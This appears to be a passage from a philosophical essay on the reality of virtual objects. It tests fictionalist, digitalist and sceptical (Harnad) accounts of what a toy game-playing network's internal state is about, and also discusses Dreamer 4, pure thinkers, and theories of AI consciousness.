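Espen Aarseth, another game scholar, thinks that some virtual objects are neither fictional nor real. He contrasts Smaug, the dragon in Tolkien's *The Hobbit*, with the dragons in the online game *EverQuest*. Smaug consists only of signs, whereas a dragon in the game also has a working model behind it, which responds to players and lets them test its limits. Aarseth (2007), in *Doors and Perception*, calls the *EverQuest* dragons virtual and treats this as a separate mode of existence. A single game can contain both fictional and virtual objects. In *Return to Castle Wolfenstein*, Aarseth counts most of the doors in a wartime German town as fictional because they are just pictures on the walls, and the doors that open as virtual.

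He also thinks that some objects in games are real. The labyrinth in *Pac-Man* is a real labyrinth, because players find their way through it by the same rules as visitors to the hedge maze at Hampton Court. The hedge maze in the film *The Shining* is fictional, although it looks much more like a hedge. Stanley Kubrick created the impression of a single maze by filming at least three objects that don't match.

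A fictionalist can answer that a door that opens is only a better prop than a painted one. A realist may not need the third category either. Aarseth borrows the novelist Philip K. Dick's definition of reality as whatever doesn't go away when you stop believing in it, and the model behind the *EverQuest* dragon seems to pass that test, though it isn't a dragon. In Grabarczyk's terms, the weak thesis is true of the model but the strong thesis is not. He calls the model a digital toy, which players can use to represent a fictional dragon.

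He also uses toys to argue that virtual objects don't require make-believe. The child with the banana has to imagine nearly everything about the phone. A plastic toy phone has buttons, so less is left to imagine. With a pair of phone-shaped walkie-talkies, children can also talk to each other, so they needn't pretend at all. Someone steering a model car across a lawn can imagine being a racing driver, or can just enjoy steering a model car. Fraser similarly says that playing *Tetris*, a game of falling blocks, doesn't feel like imagining anything.

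Grabarczyk reports that McDonnell and Wildman allow that a virtual object that represents only itself involves no make-believe and can be a digital object, which might cover the blocks in *Tetris*. But they treat such cases as outliers, and hold that anyone who uses a toy to represent a car is already engaged in make-believe. Grabarczyk thinks that recognizing what a toy is modelled on only invites players to pretend, and that they can decline.

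### A player that does not pretend

The network in the key-and-door game cannot pretend that the yellow patch is the object it is modelled on, because the network has no concept of that object. To pretend that a banana is a phone, a child needs a concept of a phone. The child must also keep the pretence separate from their other beliefs, so that they don't expect the banana to ring and can still eat it afterwards.

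According to Fraser, most philosophers distinguish imagining from believing and perceiving by its cognitive role, so functionalists can apply the distinction to software. K links a yellow patch directly to the scores for actions, a role that looks nothing like that of pretence. The network has no second state that represents the patch as merely a patch while K represents it as a key. If K is like any ordinary mental state, it is more like a perception or a belief.

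The difficulty for fictionalism comes from agents that have learned only from the game. Other artificial agents might be able to pretend. For example, a language model that has learned about metal keys from human writing and then plays the same game might represent the key as something that would sink in a pond, and also represent that nothing would happen in the game, because the programmer wrote no rule for ponds. If it used the first representation to follow the story and the second to choose its actions, it would have roughly what Juul calls the double consciousness of human players, who think of a virtual object both as a full fictional thing and as something with a few programmed uses. Whether it would feel like anything to be such a model is a separate question.

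People who watch such an agent can pretend on its behalf that the moving square on the board is a thief who wants the key. *Virtual Fictional Actions* suggests that fictionalists can treat users as characters or actors within the fiction. The network could supply a character's behaviour, but it isn't an actor, since it doesn't know that there is a fiction. K would then be part of the prop, and would help to make it fictional that the thief has seen a key. We would learn from this what the thief thinks, but not what K is about.

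A fictionalist could say that K's long-arm role doesn't reach any object, because there is no key, and that K therefore refers to nothing, as "phlogiston" did. This makes it hard to explain why the network does so well. It also removes the difference between success and failure inside the game. We would like to say that K is correct when applied to the key and incorrect when applied to a painted tile with no record behind it, but we can't if K refers to nothing in either case.

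Alternatively, the role might be connected to the fictional key through the people who designed the game. Walton's definition concerns social function, and a doll keeps its function while it is in a box. The programmer meant the yellow patch to make players imagine a key, so it is a prop for a key even when only networks are playing. Harman's theory might allow K to inherit this content, much as a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches relies on experts for the content of "elm".

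But someone who relies on experts intends to use the word as they do, and the network has no such intention. The content of K would also depend on facts that make no difference to the network. If the programmer rewrote the instruction booklet so that the yellow patch was a coin and the door was a toll gate, K would be about a coin, although nothing in the computer had changed. In the computer version of Twin Earth, by contrast, the simulator at least was different.

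A functionalist faces a further problem, because a fictional key has no effects and so can't play any part in a functional role. The programmer's idea of a key did have effects, and that idea came from metal keys. If we followed the causes back that far, K might turn out to be about metal keys, and it would be wrong every time because there are none on the board. On Fraser's own theory, K could at least be about something that exists. He holds that virtual objects are social objects, and that they depend on the states of a computer while social and other factors "anchor" them. But his Mario example suggests that a new story could still change which objects there are, so the problem with the booklet remains.

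The most plausible answer for a fictionalist is that K's role ends at the prop. The prop explains why the network succeeds with the key and fails with the painted tile. Koch is willing to accept realism about perfect, permanent simulations, and defends fictionalism only for the virtual worlds that people visit. The key-and-door game is far from a perfect simulation, but the network isn't visiting it from anywhere else.

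The fictionalist still has to say which prop K is about. Fraser imagines a player who turns off the monitor and speakers and keeps playing. There still seem to be facts about what is happening in the game, and he thinks the fictionalist's props can't account for them. Walton's unnoticed stump suggests in reply that the stored data can be a prop even when nobody can see its effects. If so, record 17 and the image are both props, and record 17 is the better candidate for what K is about because it explains why the door opens.

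A drawback of this answer is that it is almost exactly what a digitalist says about the network. The two sides would disagree only about whether to call record 17 a key. The fictionalist also can no longer give the neat answer to the computer version of Twin Earth, at least for the network, because K would be about different data in the two versions. On this view, if a person and a network played the same version side by side, both would be responding to record 17, but only the person would be thinking about a key.

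## The view that agent and simulator are one program cut off from the world

Digitalists and fictionalists can both say that the network in the key-and-door game responds to record 17, and both assume that record 17 is outside the network. A sceptic can object that the network and the simulator are parts of one program, which has no contact with anything beyond the computer. On this view, a mind in a vat that is given a simulator to act in is still in a vat, which now includes the simulator.

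The equations for the game seem to support the sceptic. As before, w is what the simulator stores, m is the agent's state, a is its action, and D, A and U are the drawing routine, the agent and the update rule. If we put the drawing routine inside the agent's line, the image disappears:

(m′, a) = A(m, D(w))

w′ = U(w, a)

We can then combine these two lines into a single rule, and the action disappears too:

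(w′, m′) = F(w, m)

Nothing enters or leaves F, the combined program. Its machine table would have no column for inputs, so even K's long-arm role would end inside the machine.

The computer may not need the image. The board has a limited number of arrangements, so a programmer who wanted a faster game could work out in advance how the network's first layer responds to each of them, and then skip the drawing. The network would make the same moves without the computer ever producing the image's 12,288 numbers, so the image would be a convenience for the programmer rather than the agent's eye.

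### The furnace and the forest fire

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, gives a deeper reason for thinking that such a program is cut off. He thinks that synthetic life, which someone might build out of unusual materials, is possible, but that virtual life, which exists only as a computation, is not.

Harnad's argument applies to computation in general. A computer manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes, which are arbitrary. The key's number could be 52 instead of 17, as long as the door's record changed to match. People can interpret the symbols as a key and a door, but Harnad says this meaning is no more in the computer than a book's meaning is in its ink. He compares this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. He also relies on John Searle's Chinese Room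 argument, in which someone follows a program's rules for answering letters in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.

Our own thoughts can't depend on an interpreter in this way. As Harnad points out in *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity* (1995), the interpreter's thoughts would then need another interpreter, and so on without end. The symbol grounding problem is his name for the task of connecting symbols to what they are about without anyone's help.

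A simulated world doesn't solve this problem, because it consists of more symbols. Harnad imagines a simulation of the solar system that matches every property of the sun and planets. It could predict their positions far into the future, but it would contain no motion, mass or gravity, just as a virtual furnace isn't hot. He calls such a program a "symbolic oracle", meaning that people can consult it about the real thing. Chris Langton, a founder of artificial life research, once challenged him on this by asking him to imagine a computer that simulated the early biosphere so well that it eventually evolved a virtual Langton and a virtual Harnad, who had the same conversation. Harnad accepted that every property of the real biosphere would have a counterpart in the program, but he still denied that anything in it would be alive.

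*Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (1994) describes two versions of a virtual forest fire. One is only code, and the other adds devices that give people the sight, sound, smell and heat of a fire. Harnad says the second isn't a forest fire either, even though it can warm someone's face, because a forest fire happens to trees and can spread. A virtual fire can affect the world by giving people ideas or sensations, but not in the way a real fire does.

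In *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* (1994), Harnad applies the argument to agents. He says that a virtual robot in a virtual world is merely a symbol system that people can interpret as moving, seeing and thinking. Joining the robot's program to the world's program therefore makes a larger ungrounded system, in which the robot's symbols have more symbols to interact with.

A simulated furnace gives off no real heat, but not all properties are like heat, since a simulated pocket calculator really can give the right answer to a sum. The furnace example doesn't settle whether being about something is more like heating a room or more like adding. Harnad would say that even the calculator's answers mean something only to its users, but this relies on his account of symbols, so the furnace illustrates his conclusion without giving it much independent support.

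One might also object that K is a state of a neural network, not a symbol. Harnad limits his 1993 argument to systems that manipulate separate symbols. He is inclined to exempt analog systems, which work with continuously varying physical quantities, and would also exempt a neural network made of physical units that work in parallel. However, most networks run as calculations on digital computers, and in *Vector Grounding?*, his later comments on language models, he counts calculations with lists of numbers as symbol manipulation. By his standard, his argument applies to the key network if it runs on an ordinary computer but might not apply if it runs on special hardware, even if it makes the same moves on both.

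### What sensors would add

Harnad thinks that a grounded system needs transducers, which convert one form of energy into another, as a camera converts light into electrical signals. A simulated camera converts only simulated light. He also argues that Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't work against a machine that sees. Someone who worked only on the camera's output would leave out part of the machine, and someone who looked at the scene themselves would be seeing.

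Harnad requires a robot to recognize, sort, handle and describe the things its symbols are about, as well as people can and for a lifetime, so having sensors is not enough. He calls this the Total Turing Test, because the original requires only a convincing written conversation. Once a robot has grounded some words directly, it can use language to ground others. For example, a robot that can pick out horses and striped things can learn what a zebra is from the description "striped horse". In his comments on language models, Harnad says that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions.

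In *Harnad responds*, his reply to the computer scientist Michael Dyer, Harnad sees no problem with a real robot that has full human abilities and interacts with a virtual world. He objects when the robot is virtual too. So the sceptic's expanding vat doesn't quite match his view, because he cares much more about whether physical energy reaches a sensor than about whether a computer produced it.

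This has an odd consequence for the key-and-door game. Suppose an engineer displays the board on a monitor, points a camera at it and feeds the camera's signal to the network. Light is now part of the path from record 17 to K, but the record still determines where the yellow appears. If K wasn't about the record before, it is hard to see how adding a monitor and a camera could change that. Harnad could answer that the key network has nothing like human abilities, so a camera wouldn't ground it anyway. But then his argument depends mostly on the abilities, and we need a reason to think that an agent couldn't have the relevant ones inside a virtual world.

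Harnad also thinks that a system's past contact with the world does not keep its symbols grounded. In the mailing-list message *Re: Turing Test* (2000), he considers a robot that has passed the Total Turing Test, then loses its sensors and limbs and has its remaining circuits connected to a simulated environment. Harnad says that only an ungrounded symbol system would be left, and he compares the operation to killing a person. Harman would probably interpret the robot's states by its normal context, which was the physical world, as he does with his radar aimer on a laboratory bench.

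### The 1992 symposium

Harnad had already defended his view of interpretation in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (1992), a published electronic debate with the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Donald Perlis and the philosopher Ned Block. Programmers describe a running computer at several levels, from its circuits up to, say, a word processor, and they call the higher levels virtual. The debate was about virtual minds rather than virtual worlds, and asked whether a mind could exist at one of these higher levels even if whatever carried out the program's steps understood nothing.

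Perlis thought that if Searle memorized the Chinese program and carried it out in his head, he might produce a second mind that understood Chinese, without Searle being aware of it. The computational theory then predicts that Searle himself would not understand Chinese, so Perlis thought that using his ignorance against the theory begged the question. He compared Searle to someone who follows rules about pixels and motors that amount to brilliant chess, without knowing that it is chess. Harnad replied that this would not be chess, because chess needs a player, and here there would only be symbols that people could interpret as chess. He accepted that Searle's argument was not a proof, but it showed that the theory had an implausible consequence, and he thought this was enough to reject it.

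Hayes raised a different objection, that a person who consciously follows a program's rules isn't running the program, any more than a programmer is when tracing code with a pencil to find a mistake. The person could decide to take a nap, whereas in a computer the program physically causes the next state. Block answered that deciding to obey the rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that the rules control. He said that if the person interrupts the work to say "Shut up" in English, the program is still running, though badly. Hayes thought such an interruption showed that it had never been running. Harnad agreed with Block on this point, because he thought that to run a program, a system only has to go through the right states in the right order, whatever causes it to do so.

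Hayes's point about causes matters for K even if he was wrong about Searle. A running program is a physical mechanism, and its parts affect one another whether or not anyone reads them. To avoid reading too much into such mechanisms, Harnad suggested encrypting the symbols in a code we don't know, then crediting them with meaning only so far as they have causal connections with real objects. If we encrypted the memory of the key-and-door game, nobody who looked at it would see a key. But an engineer could still discover by experiment that altering one region of memory changes K, and that the network's next action may then change that same region.

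### Connections that need no interpreter

The engineer's experiment suggests a simple reply to Harnad. Record 17 affects what the network does even if nobody is watching. The game is therefore unlike a dictionary, where crossing out one entry doesn't affect the others.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1993), in *The Digital Computer as Red Herring*, argued that whether data in a computer refer to outside things presumably depends on causal links, and that these are easy to provide because any transducer will do, even a teletype with someone at the other end who can see. Harnad replied that "virtual causal connections to a virtual world are not causal connections at all". He made a similar point to David Powers, who had proposed a virtual version of the Total Turing Test. Harnad argued that links between symbols could lead only to more symbols, and that a simulated robot could at best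 provide a blueprint for a real one.

Harnad's reply to McDermott seems wrong if we apply it to record 17. The connection between the record and K consists of voltages in a real computer, and Harnad's 1993 paper accepts that physical symbols and their interactions exist. He is right that K has no causal connection with a metal key in the virtual world, because no such key exists. But digitalists need only the connection with the record, and so do fictionalists who think K's role ends at the prop.

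A better objection is that connections between symbols are too common to show that one symbol is about another. Nearly every variable in a program depends on others, and we don't usually say that it is about them. Also, if K were about whatever it depended on, it could never be mistaken, because when the painted tile produced K, K would be about the painted tile. The experiment shows that K has a real connection to something outside the network, but it takes a further argument to show that K is about that thing.

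### If our own world were computed

Harnad's argument may also prove too much. If physicists discovered that our universe was a computation on a machine, our brains and the trees around us would be parts of one program. By Harnad's reasoning, our thoughts about trees would then mean something only to an outside interpreter. Most of us would sooner reject that reasoning than accept that we had never thought about a tree.

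In the blog post *Appearance and Reality* (2022), Harnad responds that this confuses virtual reality with simulation. A real person can put on goggles and gloves and handle a virtual coconut. We could simulate the goggles, the gloves and the person too, but the result would be a computer simulation with nobody in it, and no longer virtual reality. He accuses Chalmers of making this mistake. In *12 Points on Confusing Virtual Reality with Reality*, he adds that people who believe they might be simulated have mistaken interpretable symbols for their real selves. He would therefore deny that our world could be a simulation with us inside it.

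Some people object that everything in physics is a computation. He replies in the 1994 paper on symbol manipulation that, if so, learning that thought is computation doesn't help us find out which physical process it is. He also thinks the claim is probably false. Things that fly all obey the same differential equations, he argues, and a plane that only implemented the right program couldn't take anyone to Seattle.

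This works against a loose use of the word "computation", but it doesn't rule out a machine whose operations underlie the planes, the equations and us. To rule that out, Harnad would have to argue that his thoughts mean something, that symbols in a pure computation don't, and that therefore no such machine exists. I would be surprised if he could settle a question about the basis of physics just by reflecting on his own thoughts, so I think this is a serious problem for his view. Chalmers avoids some of the dispute by placing people's minds outside the matrix. Harnad might not object to that if those minds had real senses.

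### Two systems on one machine

Even if everything in the game is computation, the network and the simulator can still be separate systems. Chalmers's simulated creatures, whose minds lie outside their physical world, show how sharply the two can differ. In an early note, *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True* (1990), he writes that if these creatures looked inside their heads, they would find an empty box and might conclude that their minds were non-material. He wanted to show that Cartesian dualism is less outlandish than people suppose.

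The note shows that where a computation runs doesn't determine what counts as outside the agent. An engineer could move the key network to a second computer in another building and connect it to the simulator with a cable, and the images and actions would stay the same. In both arrangements, record 17 affects the network only through the image, and the network affects the record only by returning an action. A programmer can therefore rewrite the simulator without changing the network, as in the computer version of Twin Earth.

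This also weakens the argument from the single rule F. In principle, one rule with no inputs could also describe a person and everything that ever affects them, but that wouldn't cut the person off from the things around them. A closed system can have parts that are outside one another and interact.

The faster game, which skips the drawing, is a harder case. Its first layer still responds only to facts that would have shown up in the image, so we can find a boundary there. But a programmer could keep merging the two programs until altering any part of one always altered the other. The sceptic could then fairly say that the agent in this version of the game had no environment. Whether an agent has an outside depends on how its program works, which engineers can investigate by changing one part and seeing what happens to the rest.

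Harnad would probably accept this and say that separating the programs gives us two ungrounded systems instead of one. In *Re: Chalmers on Computation* (2000), he tells a correspondent that a virtual robot in a virtual world is "straight back to T2", his name for the test that uses only written symbols. His complaint would then be that the agent has the wrong kind of outside world. This claim is weaker than the sceptic's, and a functionalist can accept it for metal keys while still counting record 17 as the far end of K's role.

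### Where the agent ends

The boundary between agent and simulator is less clear when an agent learns inside a world model that is part of its own network. Dreamer 4 practises this way, whereas Genie 3 generates worlds for people and separate agents to use. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap describe Dreamer 4 and test it in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and turn them into tools. Getting a diamond takes a long series of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe, and can require more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

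Training has three stages. First, the network learns from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict how the picture will change after each action. Next, it acquires a component called a policy, which learns to choose actions as the human players did, and another component that predicts rewards. In the last stage, the policy practises in the world model. It chooses an action, the world model generates what happens next, and the reward component scores the result. Training then makes actions that led to high scores more likely. The agent doesn't play Minecraft at any point in training.

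When the researchers ran the agent in the game, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent. It found a diamond in only 0.7 percent of its hour-long attempts, but no earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings.

Suppose the world model generates a tree during the last stage, and the policy chooses to chop it. If the agent is the whole network, the tree is one of the agent's states. The sceptic's description then fits this stage rather well, because the actions and their consequences stay inside the agent. If the agent is only the policy, the world model is its environment and the tree is outside the agent.

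The design gives some support to the narrower choice. The policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, can read the world model's internal states, but the world model can't read the policy's. The agent's current task can therefore affect the generated future only through the actions the agent chooses. Similarly, the simulator in the key-and-door game receives only the number of an action. But the policy depends on the same internal processing that generates the pictures, while the key network works from finished ones, so it would be strange to describe the policy as a complete agent looking at a world.

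Even if we count the whole network as the agent, its training depended on something outside it, because the recordings that shaped the world model's predictions came from Minecraft. Similarly, a person planning a journey in their head only imagines the streets, but the plan can still be about real streets, and it can fail if one of them is closed. If Dreamer 4's world model wrongly generated diamonds whenever the policy dug up dirt, the policy might learn to dig up dirt. Nothing in the last stage of training would correct the mistake, which would appear only when the agent played Minecraft.

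Harnad would object that Minecraft is made of symbols too. He told Powers that nobody could simply unplug a virtual robot from its virtual world and plug it into the real one. Dreamer 4 moves successfully from one world to another, but both are virtual, so it isn't a counterexample. However, its connection to Minecraft gives it a standard of success that it didn't produce itself. The sceptic's description would fit much better a network that generated its whole world from random settings and had never received data from anywhere else, because that network would have no such standard.

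## The view that an agent needs no outside world to think or be conscious

The key-and-door network may not need anything outside it for K to be about. Digitalists and fictionalists look for such a thing, and sceptics object that nothing outside the network is suitable. Block's short-arm roles stop at an agent's inputs and outputs. If those roles fix everything that matters about a mind, the same agent has the same mental life in a game, a robot or a vat, and we can study that mental life without deciding whether virtual keys are real.

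Suppose an engineer builds a physical version of the game. A motorized cart moves around a tabletop marked out in sixty-four squares, and a camera looks down on a yellow key and a small locked door. Software turns each photograph into the same 64 by 64 pixels the simulator would draw, and the cart carries out whichever of the six actions the network returns. If the software does this perfectly, every number that enters or leaves the network is the same as in the game. A short-arm functionalist then has to say that the network thinks and feels the same things in both places, if it thinks or feels anything. In practice, slipping wheels and camera noise might change the network's states a little, but they would do so by changing its inputs, and the same noise in the game would have the same effect.

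Block's two-factor theory is more modest than the view that an agent needs no outside world, since it explains reference by a separate relation to the world. Anyone who holds the stronger view has to explain how a state could be a thought or an experience without any such relation.

### Treating an input as caused from outside

Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* that a causal connection with an external world is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. In their view, an agent needs sensory and motor representations that it treats as coming from outside, and it must try to explain them with a model of that outside. A brain in a vat can do this, so it can have meaningful thoughts even though it is cut off from the world.

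Their paper describes two virtual toddlers, Abby and Billy, who hear coyotes outside their granny's house at night. Each infers that some new kind of thing is making the noise, opens a mental file for it and stores guesses about what it is like. The howls are only signals from a simulator, but both toddlers reason from them to something that could have produced them.

By this standard the key-and-door network probably doesn't think, because nothing in it marks the yellow patch as a sign of anything else. A more complex agent on a larger board might remember where it last saw the key and predict what it would see when it went back. If it found bare floor there, it might have to decide whether something had moved the key or the picture was faulty. An agent that could tell these possibilities apart would be treating its images as evidence, whatever was producing them.

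Oved and colleagues use their criterion to exclude large language models, even those that accept images, because such models supposedly don't treat text as something a speaker meant or images as something an object caused. Their evidence is thin. They cite a 2024 experiment in which language models could describe a ball correctly but couldn't work out how a round object would affect the stability of a structure. This suggests that those models had a poor model of the world, not that they had none. An agent that gets an unexpected error message and looks for the faulty file seems to treat the message as having a cause. Some agents built on language models therefore probably meet the criterion, unless "treating" requires more than this, in which case it is less clear that the virtual toddlers meet it. Oved and colleagues leave open whether simulated minds are minds or are more like simulated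 hurricanes.

Their method also suggests a way around the dispute over what K is about. People who build both an agent and its world can list everything that caused a particular mental file and everything the agent does with it. Oved and colleagues think that with such a list, we no longer need to ask whether Abby's file is the concept of a coyote. We could similarly stop asking whether K is the concept of a key. But the list for K would include record 17, so compiling it would still involve looking outside the agent.

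### Thinking without senses

A more radical possibility is an agent with no inputs at all. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) calls beings "pure thinkers" if they can think but have never been able to sense and have no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, in which a man comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they can't feel one another, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers points out that this man doesn't quite qualify, because he has senses that he isn't using. A better example would be an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

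Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker, and that this is a good reason to think one is possible unless something defeats the inference. Externalism, the view that thoughts depend on a thinker's surroundings, might defeat it. But Putnam's arguments show only that some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, depend on surroundings. To rule out pure thinkers, an externalist would have to show that all thoughts do, and it is hard to see how a Twin Earth case could show this for thoughts about the number two.

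A long-arm functionalist can accept much of this. Harman already made an exception for logical concepts, and might do the same for arithmetic. The example also limits what we can conclude about a network that generates its whole world from random settings, because a proof doesn't need the outside standard that the network's pictures lack.

Chalmers thinks pure thinkers could also have concepts such as self, cause and law, wonder what causes their thoughts, and speculate about quantities related by laws. But they couldn't fully grasp what red or dancing is, and their idea of space would be purely mathematical. They probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water either, except under a description such as "the stuff with these features". If they could also exchange text with people, they could think about Obama through the people who mention him. Chalmers adds that two identical thinkers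 who exchange text, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would use "water" to refer to different liquids.

Pure thinkers give little support to a short-arm account of K. If K is a thought at all, it is about a particular thing nearby, and a pure thinker can't have thoughts of that kind. The key-and-door network also isn't a pure thinker, because any input from the environment counts as a sense under Chalmers's working definition.

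### Content that comes from experience

Terence Horgan thinks that even thoughts about particular things can get their content from within, provided that the thinker is conscious. Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask readers to imagine a being whose whole experience is exactly like their own, but who may be a brain in a vat. You and this duplicate both seem to see a picture hanging crooked. For either experience to be accurate, there must be a picture there and it must be crooked. You might both then seem to check it with a level. Horgan and Tienson conclude that you share a kind of content with your duplicate, and they argue that it doesn't depend on your surroundings:

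1. Experience alone determines a widespread kind of mental content.
2. Only what is inside the head determines what experience is like, although outside things can cause experiences.
3. So what is inside the head determines that kind of content.

Thoughts still need an outside world to refer to anything. A thought about Bill Clinton presupposes that a certain person exists, and the thinker's experience determines what someone must be like to be that person. If someone fits, the thought is about him. No one fits in the case of a brain that has always been in a vat, so its thoughts about "Bill Clinton" have the same inner content as ours but refer to no one. Its experience of its surroundings is systematically wrong.

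If the key-and-door network has no experiences, K has no content of this kind, however well the network plays. If it does, K's content depends on what those experiences present. Our own duplicate in a vat is badly wrong because human experience presents solid objects in a three-dimensional room. An experience that presented only a bright patch to one side could be wrong in fewer ways.

Horgan has since used this view to argue against virtual realism in *Why Virtual Worlds Aren't Real* (2024). According to Chalmers's reply, the argument starts from an intuition that goes back to Descartes, that a brain in a vat is mostly wrong about its world. Horgan thinks attention to our experience supports this intuition. On his account, we are directly acquainted with spatial properties and attribute them to the things around us. A brain in a vat attributes the same properties to the things around it,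 but those things don't have them.

Chalmers answers that Horgan does not directly address his arguments for realism, such as the one that photons are whatever plays the photon role. He suspects that Horgan would deny that physical theories describe only structure. He sees a drawback in this: on Horgan's view, it might be that nothing around us has the spatial properties we experience, and our physics would then be false even if its mathematics was right and its predictions succeeded. Chalmers prefers to say that the physics would still be true.

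He also tries to explain why the intuition about the vat is so strong. He thinks that perception has a kind of content he calls Edenic, after the Garden of Eden. This content presents apples as having a primitive Redness and everything as being in one absolute Space. Perception and belief also have ordinary content, which is less demanding. An apple is red in the ordinary sense if it has whatever property plays the role of redness. Science has shown that apples lack primitive Redness, but they are still red in this ordinary sense. Science also strongly suggests that there is no Edenic Space, yet the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If we are in a simulation, the Edenic content of our experience is false, which accounts for the intuition, but our ordinary beliefs can still be true.

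Horgan holds a very similar view about colour. He thinks colour experiences are always inaccurate, but judgements about colour are often true, and concern the physical properties that play the colour roles. He doesn't extend this to simulations, because he thinks digital properties fail certain "reference-eligibility constraints". One constraint is that the objects we perceive must have the properties, and he holds that we perceive no genuine objects in a simulation. Chalmers replies that we perceive digital objects, and that it is far from clear what the constraints are or what justifies them. He adds that the intuition about the vat can't justify them, because it mostly concerns Edenic content.

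Horgan and Chalmers disagree mainly about space. Horgan thinks real space is Edenic, meaning that it is just as experience presents it. Chalmers objects that experience presents space as Euclidean, non-relative and fundamental, whereas the space of modern physics is non-Euclidean, relative and perhaps not fundamental. Horgan might reply that experience doesn't commit us on these points. Chalmers allows that this may be partly right, but he finds it hard to reconcile Edenic space with relativity. He also argues that even if physics hasn't yet undermined Edenic space, a more radical discovery could. If we learned we were in a simulation, our judgements about space could still be true of the digital relations that play the role of space.

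Horgan already gives this kind of account for colour, so he seems to need a reason for not giving it for simulations. But on this reply, some content, namely Edenic content, still comes from experience alone. An unconscious network would have no such content. At most, K could have a content like "whatever plays the key role", and something outside the network would have to play that role.

### Whether surroundings affect experience

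Short-arm functionalism implies that if K were a conscious experience, it would be the same on the tabletop as in the game. Other theorists agree that surroundings make no difference, because they think the brain's intrinsic properties determine what an experience is like. Some of them identify experiences with particular neural properties, so they may doubt that a silicon network feels anything in either place.

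Externalists about experience think that an agent's experience can depend on its surroundings. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz sets out a version that Fred Dretske and Michael Tye defend. On this version, to experience something as round is to be in a suitable internal state that round things normally cause and that normally leads to appropriate behaviour. Colours work the same way, and the redness of a tomato is a way its surface reflects light. A brain that had spent its whole life alone in a vat would have no such connection with round things, so it couldn't have our experience of a tomato, even if it was an exact copy of one of our brains.

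Dretske's version belongs to a broader theory of mind. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske holds that all mental facts are representational facts, and that all representational facts are facts about informational functions. In *The Representational Theory of Qualia*, Lycan also argues that two people could be identical molecule for molecule and have different experiences. He thinks nothing intrinsic to the brain distinguishes a red appearance from a green one, so the difference must lie in what the brain represents. By "green" he means a public property that some physical objects have. In his view, someone with a green after-image is representing a green blob in the room, although there isn't one.

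On the tabletop, yellow paint is one of the normal causes of K, so K could be an experience of yellow. Nothing in the game has to be yellow, because the image is a list of numbers that the computer doesn't have to show on a screen. If K tracks those numbers or the contents of record 17, it is hard to say what an experience with that content would be like, but there is no obvious reason why it should be like seeing yellow. So if an engineer trained one copy of the network on the tabletop and another in the game, the two could have different experiences while receiving the same numbers. It is also possible that neither copy is conscious, because externalists don't claim that every state that tracks something is an experience.

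The computer version of Twin Earth makes this harder to believe. A network trained on the version without record 17 might experience the key differently, even though it received exactly the same images. An externalist could avoid this by saying that K tracks something the two versions share, such as which square the key is on. Lycan might accept the difference instead. He argues that if identical people in different surroundings had the same experiences but represented entirely different things, nobody could know that they shared those experiences. That argument seems to count equally against the claim that a new data structure would change what the network feels.

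Pautz thinks brain research favours the internalists. Blue looks more like purple than like green, but blue surfaces reflect light in a way that is, if anything, closer to that of green surfaces. Similarities between colour experiences do match similarities between patterns of activity in V4, an area of the brain's visual system. So for colour at least, the internal states seem to be a better guide to experience than the properties they track.

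This evidence supports the short-arm view, but Pautz also raises a puzzle for internalists. If a lifelong brain in a vat has an experience of something round, it represents roundness without ever having been connected to anything round. He can find no physical or functional relation that would explain this. He suggests that internalists should accept this sort of representation as irreducible, although brain states ground it. A short-arm functionalist will find this hard to accept, because functionalism aims to explain mental states by their causes and effects.

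### Virtual bodies and shared worlds

Some practical tests of consciousness treat virtual bodies much as a short-arm functionalist would. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2023) derives indicators of consciousness, including agency and embodiment, from scientific theories, on the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. A system has agency if it learns from feedback and chooses its outputs in pursuit of goals, especially if it responds flexibly when goals compete. It has embodiment if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses the model in perception or control. Neither indicator requires a physical body, and the paper's case studies include a network that controls a simulated rodent. A later version, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), uses such indicators to adjust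 confidence that a system is conscious.

The key-and-door network has some agency, since it learned to fetch the key, but it has only one goal. It has no embodiment unless training has also given it a model of how its actions change the image, in which case it would count as embodied in the game. A factory robot that repeats a fixed routine would not count as embodied, even though it has a metal arm.

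Shanahan (2024) argues in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that we can sensibly ask whether something is conscious only if we could, at least in principle, "engineer an encounter" with it, so the right internal organization is not enough. He draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that we learned to talk about consciousness by living among others in a shared world. We can meet an octopus, for example, by putting on a wetsuit and scuba gear. Shanahan also imagines a featureless white cube from the Moon that turns out to be running two computations. One simulates a world of objects, and the other acts in that world by controlling one of the objects. Engineers could meet this alien agent by adding another object to the simulation and controlling it from outside.

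We can more easily meet an agent in a video game, with goggles or just a screen and a controller. Shanahan therefore allows that virtual agents could be candidates for consciousness, while a chatbot that only exchanges text could not. A candidate must also behave with a purpose we can recognize. It should keep pursuing its goals when it meets unfamiliar objects or when a person interferes. In the key-and-door game, a programmer could add a second player who moves the key while the network is heading towards it. If the network still went to the key's old square and tried to pick it up there, we would have little reason to say it was aware of the key.

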